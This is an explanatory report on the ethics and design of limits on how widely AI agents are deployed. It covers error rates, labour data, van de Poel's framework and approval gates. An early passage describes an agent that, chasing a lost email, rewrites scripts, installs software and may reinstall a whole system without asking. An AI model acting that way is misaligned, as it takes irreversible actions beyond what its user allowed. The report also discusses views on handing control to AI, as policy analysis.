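# Limiting how far AI agents may be scaled up: ethical grounds, approvals, compute thresholds and caps

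## The difference between limiting what AI can do and limiting how widely it is used

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, with limited human direction. Most rules for AI concern what a system can do and whether it is safe enough to release. Limits on scale concern how many agents may run, how long they may run, how much authority they may have, and how large a share of an activity, such as lending or customer service, they may handle. These limits can apply even to agents that work as their makers intended. Some supporters worry about accidents, others about jobs, consent or who ends up in control, so the case for limits is partly ethical.

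### How an agent works and who runs it

A tool here is any software that an agent can operate, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment system. Tools separate an agent from a chatbot. *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom*, a United Nations University blog post of April 2026, says that an agent can take wrong actions, whereas a chatbot can give wrong answers. Its example is an agent that fails to find an old email. In steps that each look sensible by themselves, the agent rewrites its search script, installs missing software, breaks something else in the process, and may end up reinstalling the whole system without asking.

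Amazon Web Services provided a commercial example on 30 November 2026, when it announced new features for its customer-service product. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an agent that can handle the whole case when a customer receives the wrong item. The agent verifies the order, confirms the mistake, generates a return address and issues the refund. An employee takes over if the refund exceeds a limit the company has approved in advance, or if the case needs human judgment.

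The agent runs on a model, the mathematical system that processes the customer's message and selects the next step. Engineers train the model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output is good. Inference means running the finished model, which happens at every step of every task. Both training and inference use compute, meaning processing on specialised chips. Engineers count compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A company uses most of the training compute before the first customer arrives. Inference compute grows with use, so a refund service with a million customers needs far more of it than one with a thousand, even with the same model.

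*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes three roles. The developer makes the model. The deployer builds an agent on the model and operates it, which includes choosing its tools and standing instructions. The user starts a particular run and gives it a goal. Companies can share a role. In the refund example, Amazon runs the platform and the retailer sets the refund limit, so both are deployers. One company can also hold every role, as in internal deployment, where a developer uses its own models before or without releasing them publicly.

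Deployers make many of the decisions about scale. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) argues that companies that train no models still shape AI's effects on society, because their choices settle into norms that other people must live with. The argument rests on political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 claim that people have by far the most freedom of choice the first time they introduce a technique. If Winner was right, a limit on scale is easiest to set while adoption is low, but that is also when there is the least evidence for it.

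### Capability rules and scale rules

Capability is what one system can do when someone runs it. Scale is how much people use agents: how many run, for how long, with what authority, and over what share of an activity. The terms can be confusing because AI engineers use "scaling" to mean training bigger models on more data, which raises capability. Scale in the sense used here grows only when someone uses the model.

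The consumer-goods company Unilever is expanding its use of AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents* (2026), the company receives about 20 million orders a year, of which about 2 million still arrive in irregular forms such as emails, spreadsheets or photographed paper forms. Agents now read, check and enter such an order in about 90 seconds, down from 15 to 20 minutes. In the 11 pilot markets, 95% of orders go through without human involvement, and Unilever plans to extend the system to more than 50 markets. That expansion may not require more capable agents. A company can also give an agent more authority without making it more capable. For example, a retailer that raises its refund limit from $50 to $500 lets the same agent refund ten times as much money per case.

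A capability rule restricts an AI system because of what it can do, while a scale rule restricts it because of how widely or intensively people use it. Either rule can prevent something the other would allow. Suppose a developer trains a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in banking software. A capability rule may forbid its release before anyone outside the laboratory has used it, when a cap on the number of running copies would have no effect. By contrast, an agent that copies order quantities from a PDF into a database comes nowhere near a threshold for dangerous capability. But if a country allowed no more than half of its wholesale orders to pass without human review, that rule would stop the agent's spread at the halfway mark.

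### Error rates and total effects

The simplest reason to care about scale is that the expected number of serious errors per day equals the number of tasks per day multiplied by the error rate. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1 task per 100,000. At 10,000 tasks a day, it would average one serious error every ten days, and a small staff could investigate and correct each one. At a billion tasks a day, the same agent, with the same test scores, would average 10,000 a day.

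| Tasks per day | Serious errors at 1 per 100,000 tasks | Error rate that would keep the total at one every ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One every ten days | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 10 a day | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 billion | 10,000 a day | 1 in 10 billion |

A regulator could respond with a capability rule that demands better reliability, but that reliability would be hard to prove. A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* independent trials produce no error, the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 10 billion would therefore take about 30 billion trials without an error, which is a month of the full billion-a-day traffic. Evidence of that kind almost always comes from use rather than from tests before release.

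The larger number of errors is not enough reason to stop at a million tasks, because the benefits multiply too and people also make mistakes. If human clerks made a serious error in 1 task per 10,000, handing a billion daily tasks to the agent would prevent 90,000 errors a day. But as the agent's use grows, so does the total burden on whoever has to notice its errors, repair them and compensate the people they hurt.

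The averages also don't show when failures happen. Shavit and colleagues describe a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time, with a few employees to handle those failures. Copies of one model share its flaws, so a single fault can disable all of them at once and leave those few employees with every application. Because this rarely happens, employees who want a larger reserve staff have little in the daily record to justify the cost. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that groups of agents fail in ways a single agent cannot, and that these failures cannot be divided up among the individual agents. Approving each agent separately would therefore not show that the group is safe.

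Even if agents made no errors, using them widely could eliminate many jobs. If agents handled 95% of Unilever's 2 million irregular orders, and each order had taken a clerk 15 to 20 minutes, they would replace roughly 475,000 to 630,000 hours of work a year. At 1,800 hours per job, that is about 260 to 350 full-time jobs in one company. If every manufacturer and wholesaler did the same, order entry could disappear as an occupation.

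People would disagree about whether that was a good outcome. The work is dull, orders would move faster, and some clerks would find better jobs. Others would lose their income because of a change nobody consulted them about, and after some years few people would remember how to do the job when the agents stopped. Shavit and colleagues list higher productivity and new chances for small firms as benefits, and displaced workers and fading human expertise as harms. Testing the agent can't settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree about how well it performs.

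### Why the two kinds of rule blur

In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems to spread more widely as they become more capable, which would increase the effects that come from having many systems in use. Competition speeds up adoption. In an example from the 2023 white paper, a software firm that believes a rival is using coding agents without supervision does the same to keep its market share, though each firm would have preferred to go slower. A capability rule that delays a model by a year therefore also delays its spread.

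Wider use can also increase capability, because someone who runs more copies of the same model gets a more capable system. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts and its solutions can be checked. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 500. Real attempts by one model are not fully independent, so the gain is usually smaller.

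Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI call this an inference gain and cite measured cases. In one, a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers had it combine its own candidate answers over several rounds. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Deployers can get further gains by giving a model better tools or dividing work among many copies of it.

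A developer's tests before release can therefore underestimate what a well-funded deployer will later get from the model, and a limit on the number of running copies is partly a limit on capability. The practical way to classify a rule is by what triggers it. A law that applies above a training-compute threshold is a capability rule, however large the threshold, because legislators use training compute as a proxy for what the model can do.

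### From "indirect impacts" to the "outer loop"

The 2023 white paper by Shavit and colleagues already contained this distinction, though it did not name the two kinds of limit. It defined "agenticness" as a matter of degree, with four components: how complex a system's goals are, how complex its environment is, how well it adapts to surprises, and how far it can work without supervision. It then proposed seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, including testing an agent for its task, requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, and making sure someone can always switch it off.

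"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" (2023) has a separate section on indirect impacts, which arise from the use of many AI systems together and from society's reaction to them. It lists four: races to adopt, the displacement of workers, shifts in the balance between attack and defence, and correlated failures. The paper says that good practice with individual agents would address these only in part, and that general requirements on the use of certain types of agent might be one further remedy. It comes no closer to proposing a limit on scale. This was understandable in 2023, when, according to the paper, GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks and mass adoption was still a forecast.

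*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) separates an "inner loop" from an "outer loop". The inner loop is the work of aligning an agent's objective through training, evaluation and the study of its internal workings. The outer loop covers who may operate a deployed agent, for how long, with whose money, at what scale, and accountable to whom. These questions remain open even if an agent passes every inner-loop test. The paper proposes a scheme in which affected people release or withhold an agent's compute. The scheme excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, for which the paper relies on a separately certified safety ceiling that public support cannot raise. This exclusion is sensible, because limiting how widely a system is used helps little if a single run could cause such harm.

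### Where current rules stand

Most of the best-known rules and proposals are capability rules, including the training compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in European and American law and the review of new models before release in the United States. Goemans and colleagues find that statutes from the European Union, New York and California, as well as developers' own safety frameworks, also concentrate on how a few companies develop and release models. They attribute this to the cost of training a leading model, which is so high that only a handful of companies do it, few enough for a regulator to watch. A scale rule, by contrast, may have to reach thousands of deployers.

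The emphasis on limiting capability leaves gaps. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the EU's AI Act regulates models and systems as technical artifacts with identifiable risks, while the risks of agents often appear when a deployer moves them into a new setting or grants them a new permission. Even proposals written for agents tend to focus on capability. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) recommends legal ceilings on a system's "agency level", with a hard stop on development or deployment beyond them, and compares these ceilings to emission standards. An emission standard limits the exhaust of each car but not the number of cars, so a city with twice as many cars still has twice the exhaust. A ceiling on agency level would similarly not limit how many agents are in use.

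### The order of a designer's tasks

A gate is a point at which expansion stops unless someone meets a stated condition. Early decisions in designing a gate constrain later ones.

1. State the ethical ground, which is the moral reason for the limit, such as consent, fairness or human control. A gate that protects clerks' livelihoods will look different from a gate that protects customers from errors.
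2. Choose a measure of scale that tracks this ground. Tasks per day suits a worry about errors, while the share of an occupation's work suits a worry about jobs.
3. Decide whether compute can serve as the measure, or as a substitute where nobody can count agents directly, and at what level the threshold should lie.
4. Decide how expansion proceeds. Under staged approval, a deployer gets permission to expand in steps, and each step depends on evidence from the step before.
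5. Decide where evidence should make no difference. A cap is a fixed upper limit on some measure of scale. A moratorium is a temporary ban on a use or on further expansion.
6. Name who decides, and how the people who bear the effects take part.
7. Work out how an inspector would detect a breach. A deployer can split one fleet of agents among five subsidiaries, or run fewer agents for longer hours, and if the inspector cannot see this, the designer has to go back to the choice of measure.

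## Stating the ethical ground for a limit

An ethical case for a limit needs a factual premise about what wide use of agents does to people, and a moral premise about what people owe one another. Evidence can refute the factual premise, but people who agree on every fact may still disagree about the moral one. Proof that a company's agents put nobody out of work would address the concern behind a rule meant to protect livelihoods, but not an objection to machines judging people.

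### Six arguments for a limit

| Ground | Factual premise: wide use of agents... | Moral premise |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | exposes people to risks of unknown size that they cannot practically avoid | Nobody should impose such risks on people who had no say |
| Work | removes jobs faster than the people in them can find comparable ones | People should not lose their livelihoods for others' convenience without help or time to adjust |
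| Control | produces more decisions than people can check, explain or reverse | Anyone subject to a serious decision is owed a person who can answer for it and change it |
| Power | lets a few people act without the many employees they once needed | Nobody should hold power that others cannot check |
| Fairness | sends most gains to owners and customers and most harms to particular groups | Those who bear the costs of a change should share its benefits |
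| Irreversibility | destroys skills and institutions that nobody can quickly rebuild | People should not close off later choices while the effects are still unknown |

Of the ethical grounds for a limit, consent applies most widely. An applicant who doesn't want an agent to decide a loan application can go elsewhere if only one bank uses agents, but if nearly every bank does, the applicant must deal with an agent or go without a loan. But the argument seems to forbid too much. Pedestrians never agreed to cars, and almost any new technology affects someone who did not agree to it. Supporters therefore have to explain what could substitute for each person's agreement.

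The argument from work concerns the loss of income, work and purpose, which have different remedies. A government can replace lost income with payments, which may cost less than holding the technology back. A limit on the speed of expansion could protect current workers' jobs. If a company has 300 order clerks, and 10% of them leave by choice each year and are not replaced, it will have about 160 after six years without dismissing anyone. Lost purpose is harder to remedy. If people need useful work to live well, neither payments nor a slower expansion would be enough, and some work would have to be reserved for people permanently. But many clerks may find no purpose in copying order numbers, and it would be hard to justify keeping them at it for their own good.

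The argument from control rests partly on how few decisions people can review. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each loan decision can check 160 in an eight-hour day, so a million decisions a day would take 6,250 reviewers. With 100 reviewers, each decision would get less than three seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that requiring a person to approve every action usually either makes approval a formality or causes the system to lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. If those work, control is a reason to stop expansion only where agents expand beyond what auditors can handle. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's broader fear that within five to twenty years nobody will understand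 finance, politics or science any more, even if no machine ever attacks anyone.

Power is a concern because an employer who wants to do something illegal normally needs employees who will go along with it, and some refuse or call a journalist. Replacing those employees with agents could remove that check. But a limit could make matters worse if permission to run agents is expensive, because large companies will get it and small ones won't. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object to policies that restrict who may have powerful AI, which they expect to increase market concentration. Concern about power therefore supports a cap on one company's share better than a cap on everyone's total.

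A supporter who defends a limit on grounds of fairness has to explain why it is better than letting agents spread, taxing the gains and compensating the losers, since a limit shrinks the gains that a government could share out. One political answer is that people who already hold the gains have little reason to agree to a transfer. Irreversibility mostly strengthens the other arguments rather than justifying a limit by itself, because a permanent change may be a good one, as the eradication of smallpox was. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, for example when a patient dies before a new treatment arrives.

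### Van de Poel's framework: technology as a social experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) works out what could replace individual consent. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to readily judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is then an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one, and the choice is whether to run it responsibly or carelessly.

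Van de Poel starts from David Collingridge's control dilemma, which is that by the time people know a technology's effects, it is usually too entrenched to change easily. This resembles Winner's point about early choices. Van de Poel prefers to introduce a technology gradually and learn from what happens, rather than rely on better prediction. He thinks prediction has limits and can distract people from likelier problems, as when nanotechnology's critics worried about tiny robots that copy themselves until they consume the planet. His gradual approach comes from thinkers such as Karl Popper, who favoured small social experiments over revolutionary change, and Charles Lindblom, who emphasised trial and error.

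Asking everyone for informed consent would not work, for three reasons. Nobody can identify all the people a technology will affect. Any one of them could veto it, however large the benefit to the rest. And when the risks are unknown, nobody has the information needed for an informed choice. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had earlier proposed letting a representative group consent on behalf of similar people. Van de Poel replies that the veto problem may remain if the group must be unanimous, and that it is doubtful whether a majority decision still counts as consent.

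He therefore went back to the principles behind consent. He compared three codes for research on human subjects, the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule, with the medical ethics principles of avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and justice. Nearly every article in the codes fitted at least one principle. He then adapted the codes' requirements into 16 conditions for technology.

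| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. Use other reasonable ways of learning about risks and benefits first. 2. Monitor data and risks while protecting privacy. 3. Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. 4. Contain risks as far as is reasonable. 5. Scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. 6. Keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in. 7. Do not undermine society's resilience. |
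| Doing good | 8. Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits. 9. Make clear who is responsible for running, monitoring, changing and stopping the experiment. |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Inform the people subject to it. 11. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. 12. Let the subjects influence how it runs. 13. Let them withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit. 15. Distribute hazards and benefits fairly. 16. Reverse any harm, or compensate for it where that is impossible. |

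Two of Van de Poel's changes to the medical rules matter most for a limit on scale. First, medical codes require expected benefits to outweigh the risks, but he requires only a reasonable expectation of social benefit, because nobody can weigh benefits and risks they do not know. Second, he replaces each subject's consent with democratic approval. Since a majority might sacrifice a minority, conditions 12 to 16 give individuals and vulnerable groups some protection.

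He regards the conditions as obligations that hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and he warns against treating them as a checklist. He is honest about how much judgment such decisions require, but a company could meet 14 of the 16 conditions and still not know whether it may expand. A regulator would therefore have to turn the conditions into firmer rules.

### Applying the conditions to AI agents

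*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies this framework to AI at work, on the grounds that workplace technology has unintended effects as often as other technology. An agent that decides loan applications is a useful test case because it affects both customers and staff.

The agent can stop being experimental at one scale and still be experimental at a larger one, even if nobody changes the software. A bank that has used it for ten million loan applications knows a lot about its error rate, but nobody has the same experience of a country where agents decide most loans. Van de Poel draws a similar distinction for nuclear power, where engineers have decades of experience with reactors but very little with storing waste for up to 10,000 years.

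Condition 5, on deliberate scaling up, fits agents well because a deployer can raise their share of cases in small steps. But the early steps can understate the harm at full scale. Suppose one bank out of ten adopts an agent that wrongly rejects sound applicants with irregular incomes. Those applicants borrow from the other nine banks, and the pilot shows little lasting harm. If all ten banks run agents on the same model, they all reject the same people. Similarly, nine other banks are still hiring loan officers during the pilot, but none may be hiring once all ten use agents. A pilot can measure the agent's errors fairly well, but to learn about that wider harm, the monitors would also have to ask where the rejected applicants and former staff went, and whether they could still go there if every bank used agents.

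Reversing the deployment takes more than switching off the agent. The bank can do that in an afternoon, but it cannot rehire and retrain 400 loan officers that quickly. Meeting conditions 3 and 6 would probably mean keeping enough trained people to take over, which would cost more as the agents' share of the work grew. The loan company that Shavit and colleagues describe found such reserve staff hard to justify.

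The conditions on autonomy protect customers better than workers. A bank can tell applicants that an agent will decide and let them ask for a person instead, but a loan officer has no similar way to opt out of a labour market where agents do the work. The officer would have to rely more on condition 12, influence over the experiment, perhaps through a union or a seat on the body that reviews each expansion. Condition 11 requires a democratically legitimate body but does not specify which one, and a city council, a national parliament and an international agency would give different people a vote.

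"Experiment" may also be the wrong word. According to *Editors’ Overview*, an introduction to papers on experiments and new technologies, Kroes argues that control loses its standard scientific meaning in systems made of both people and machines. If unemployment rises while agents spread through a whole country, officials have no otherwise identical country without agents to compare it with. Expanding in some regions before others gives a rough comparison, although workers and customers move between regions. Officials who run a social experiment should therefore expect weaker evidence than a drug trial provides.

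### Objections to limits, with replies

Much of the case against a limit comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that people can control without drastic policy. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because companies must build products and reorganise work before a new method changes much. Their moral objections to restriction do not depend on that forecast.

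Delaying approval also harms people. In the earlier example, where agents would prevent 90,000 clerical errors a day, a year's delay means accepting nearly 33 million avoidable errors. When the tasks are medical, some of those errors kill people. Regulators rarely hear from the people a faster approval would have saved, whereas people harmed by an approved system can complain. A defender of an approval requirement, though not of a general ban, can reply that regulators can count these losses among the harms of the requirement and move fastest where agents have shown a large advantage. They might review a life-saving use in a few weeks and take longer over faster order entry, where delay causes little suffering.

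Speed also matters for defence. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is merely a new tool. But it says their policy conclusions may be right, because the West must not slow its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. That is a good reason to exempt agents that find and repair security flaws, but it has little bearing on agents that process loans.

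The objection from freedom is that a company with a lawful tool and willing customers should not need permission to use it more. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that a liberal state should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they write that an intervention needs special justification if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure.

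Some limits on scale have none of these marks, as when a legislature measures harm from automated lending and then caps the lenders' own use of agents. An emergency order that freezes agents across the economy because jobs might disappear has at least two. Supporters of limits can add that freedom to do something once does not imply freedom to do it without limit. Governments set fishing quotas because a thousand boats may leave no fish where one would leave plenty, even though no single captain did anything wrong. The comparison works only if wide use of agents causes a harm that separate uses do not, which supporters have to show case by case.

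Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that regulators cannot reliably identify AI's risks before people use it, and that early rules may fix bad categories in law. For example, a rule that labels all insurance work "high-risk" would cover both deciding a claim and reading the text on a scanned form. Supporters of gradual expansion can accept most of this argument, since van de Poel proposes gradual expansion because of this same ignorance. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Better paperwork before release might not have caught the problem, but a small first stage with good monitoring probably would have.

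Their account of self-driving cars supports limits more strongly than they may have intended. Development took over two decades because safety restricted how far each round of testing could expand on the one before, and regulators could revoke a licence. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Regulators did not need to predict everything in advance, but they could count crashes, and no equally clear event marks the loss of a profession's skills.

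Disagreement about values is harder to answer with evidence. One person thinks a life without necessary work would be empty, and another can't wait to stop working. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that people with very different values can accept, which counts against a cap based only on the dignity of labour. A supporter of the cap can reply that unlimited expansion also imposes one side's values, because people who want to deal with human bank staff can't do so once banks have dismissed them. The underlying dispute is over who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the state to justify a restriction, while van de Poel expects those who introduce a technology to justify exposing people to it. Temporary limits with democratic approval are easier to defend than permanent ones under either rule.

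Finally, a limit may be less necessary because existing law already addresses much of the worry about individual errors. Banks must follow lending and discrimination law whether a person or an agent makes the decision, and a wrongly rejected applicant may be able to sue. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than rules imposed in advance, though they concede that causes are often uncertain and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development. But liability does not help a loan officer whose occupation disappears, because the bank that stopped hiring broke no law.

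For such losses they favour stronger safety nets and a fairer distribution of the gains, which may well be better than a limit if governments act. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's record on preparing for AI's harms as underwhelming. A gate that stays shut until the promised compensation is in place could address both points.

### The labour ground at the end of 2026

National statistics do not yet show mass unemployment from AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, about 5,000 a month. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.1% in October, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (Sellers, HRD America, 2026).

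The layoff count could be too low or too high. It covers only cases where a company announced cuts and named AI as the reason, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Lichtenberg notes that Goldman's own model put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June, more than twice the average from the count. But some companies may be cutting staff to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm also tracks layoffs, suggested in April that the money for these roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, adds that evidence of productivity gains at work is still scarce.

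The monthly numbers also vary widely. By Challenger's count, employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned job cuts in May, the highest monthly figure so far and roughly two fifths of all the cuts they announced. In October they blamed it for only 1,265. A rule based on one month's figure would have stopped expansion in May and allowed it in October, with little reason to think that the technology had become less of a threat to jobs.

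Goldman also estimates that construction tied to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the broader construction trend would predict. It would be a mistake to subtract one number from the other, because a new job for an electrician in Louisiana does not replace the income a graphic designer in Ohio has lost. The construction figure is also an estimate relative to a trend, and the work ends when the buildings are finished.

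The unemployment rate can also mislead. Sellers reports that it fell while employers shed 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by 178,000 people. Job growth averaged 47,000 over three months. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that by most estimates this is enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is near zero. But people who lost their jobs were taking longer to find another. The average spell of unemployment reached 27.4 weeks, the longest since December 2021. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI.

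The evidence is stronger for particular groups. Goldman sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and young technology workers have higher unemployment than technology workers overall. An August study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, cited by Faisal (2026) in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Older workers may suffer more after a layoff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job and that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest.

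Only 25.0% of American workplaces used AI in Goldman's latest figures. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bank's forecast that AI could displace about 9% of workers. The bank thinks the layoffs are likely to come in a recession, as automation layoffs have in the past. If that is right, low unemployment in a growing economy is weak evidence that expanding AI further is safe.

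Taken together, the figures do not support an economy-wide limit on the ground of lost work. They give some support to limits in particular occupations, but most of them measure AI in general, so they cannot show how much of the effect comes from agents.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Employment figures cannot settle the argument from control, which the heads of the leading AI companies disagreed about in public in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people). They reason that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive less. By the same logic, if AI can cure diseases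 and prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control would be irrational and perhaps unethical.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn life-critical and safety-critical cases over to AI. He also said that in many other cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

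Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. According to Castro, he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. In Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. All of these companies sell products that automate work, so their leaders all have a commercial interest in this debate.

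The distinction between a task and government is useful for a single agent but weakens with scale. One agent that decides one loan is completing a task. If agents on the same model decide 80% of a country's loans, the model's criteria for a good risk become the country's credit policy, though nobody voted to hand that policy over. Similarly, the safety record of self-driving cars can show that a machine drives well, but people still have to decide where cars may go and how much risk pedestrians should bear.

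Amodei and his rivals are closer in their public positions than their quarrel suggests. Mills reports that Amodei thinks it may make sense to slow or stop some deployments to limit job disruption or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI by itself. So Amodei accepts, in principle, limits even on agents that do their tasks well. But neither he nor his rivals have said clearly when such a limit should begin or end.

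### The test: what observation would open the gate?

An ethical ground can support a gate only if someone can say what observation would open the gate. Otherwise the gate is a permanent ban that its supporters have not had to defend as one. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar demand of people who want extraordinary controls. If those people cannot say where the controls would stop, others may reasonably expect the controls to keep growing. The observations below would meet this requirement for lending agents. The numbers in them are only illustrations, and a real rule would need reasons for its numbers.

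| Ground | Observation that would allow the next expansion |
|---|---|
| Consent | An elected body has approved the step, and applicants can still get a human decision at the same price within two days |
| Work | Of the staff who lost jobs in the last step, 90% have work at similar pay within a year |
| Control | For 99% of randomly chosen decisions, auditors find a named person who can explain the decision and reverse it within a week |
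| Power | No company's agents decide more than 20% of the country's loans |
| Fairness | A compensation fund has paid the people who lost income in the last step |
| Irreversibility | Banks switch off their agents for a week, without warning their staff, and people keep the service running |

The observation that would lift the limit must also be possible while the limit is in force. If a regulator demanded the 30 billion error-free trials mentioned earlier, a deployer held to 10,000 tasks a day would need more than 8,000 years to complete them, so the limit would in effect be permanent. The regulator should either accept weaker evidence for a smaller increase in scale or admit that the present limit is meant to last.

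Some moral convictions also fail the test, in their case because no evidence could change them. A lower error rate or a better appeals process would not persuade someone who believes that no machine should ever decide whether a parent keeps custody of a child. That belief may be right, but it supports a permanent exclusion, and its supporters should argue for one openly instead of asking companies for evidence.

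## Choosing a measure of scale

A gate should use a measure that rises with the harm that justifies the gate. A deployer should not be able to lower the measure by arranging the same work differently, and someone other than the deployer should be able to check it. Apart from compute, which needs separate treatment, the main candidates are the number of agents, the hours or steps they run without supervision, their authority, the number of people they affect, and their share of a sector's decisions.

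### The number of agents

Counting agents is the obvious measure of scale and probably the worst, because it is unclear what counts as one agent. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, describes a night in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built 11 features of a phone app. One session managed the work. For each feature, it started a new agent to write the code and then had two reviewers check it. Blahunka could truthfully report running one agent (the managing session), about three (the most working at once) or 34 (every session that night). A list of roles doesn't help much either. The system described in *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research*, a 2026 case study of one investigator's setup, had 18 directories for agent roles, but these did not show which roles ran on a given date.

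A deployer can get around a cap on the number of agents by having each agent do more work. Suppose a law allows each bank 100 lending agents, and an agent needs two minutes per application. Running day and night, they decide 72,000 applications a day. If the bank rewrites its software so that each agent works on 50 applications at once, the same 100 agents do the work of 5,000 and decide 3.6 million. Customers and loan officers are no better off than if the bank had run 5,000 of the original agents. A limit on each agent's work has the opposite weakness. If no agent may decide more than 1,000 applications a day, the bank can start a new agent whenever one reaches the limit.

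Outsiders would struggle to check the number of agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to tell which requests from its business customers belong to the same agent session. Even the company that runs the model would therefore depend on the deployer's records. A register of agents would also need a rule for what counts as one entry.

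The number of agents is more useful as a ratio of agents to supervisors, because that ratio bears on control. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of its users inside OpenAI at some point had five or more agents running at once, while about two thirds of users at other organisations never had more than one. The researchers counted agents as simultaneous only if their turns overlapped for more than 30 seconds. A turn is the work an agent does before it stops or hands back to the user. The 30-second threshold is reasonable for research, but in a law it would encourage deployers to split work into turns too short to count.

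### Hours and steps without supervision

The longer an agent runs without anyone checking on it, the more it can do before anyone can stop it. Unsupervised time therefore indicates how much control people have over the agent and, where the agent can do lasting damage, the risk of irreversible harm. Deployers can measure it from their logs, and model developers can observe it in their own products.

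But hours can be counted in several ways. Blahunka's overnight run lasted 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only about 3.8 of them (26%). The rest included tests, software builds and idle time. Johnston and colleagues add up overlapping turns, so one person can use more than 24 agent-hours in a day. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of turns on 11 June, while employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. These totals leave out non-interactive runs such as batch scripts, which a regulator would most want to see.

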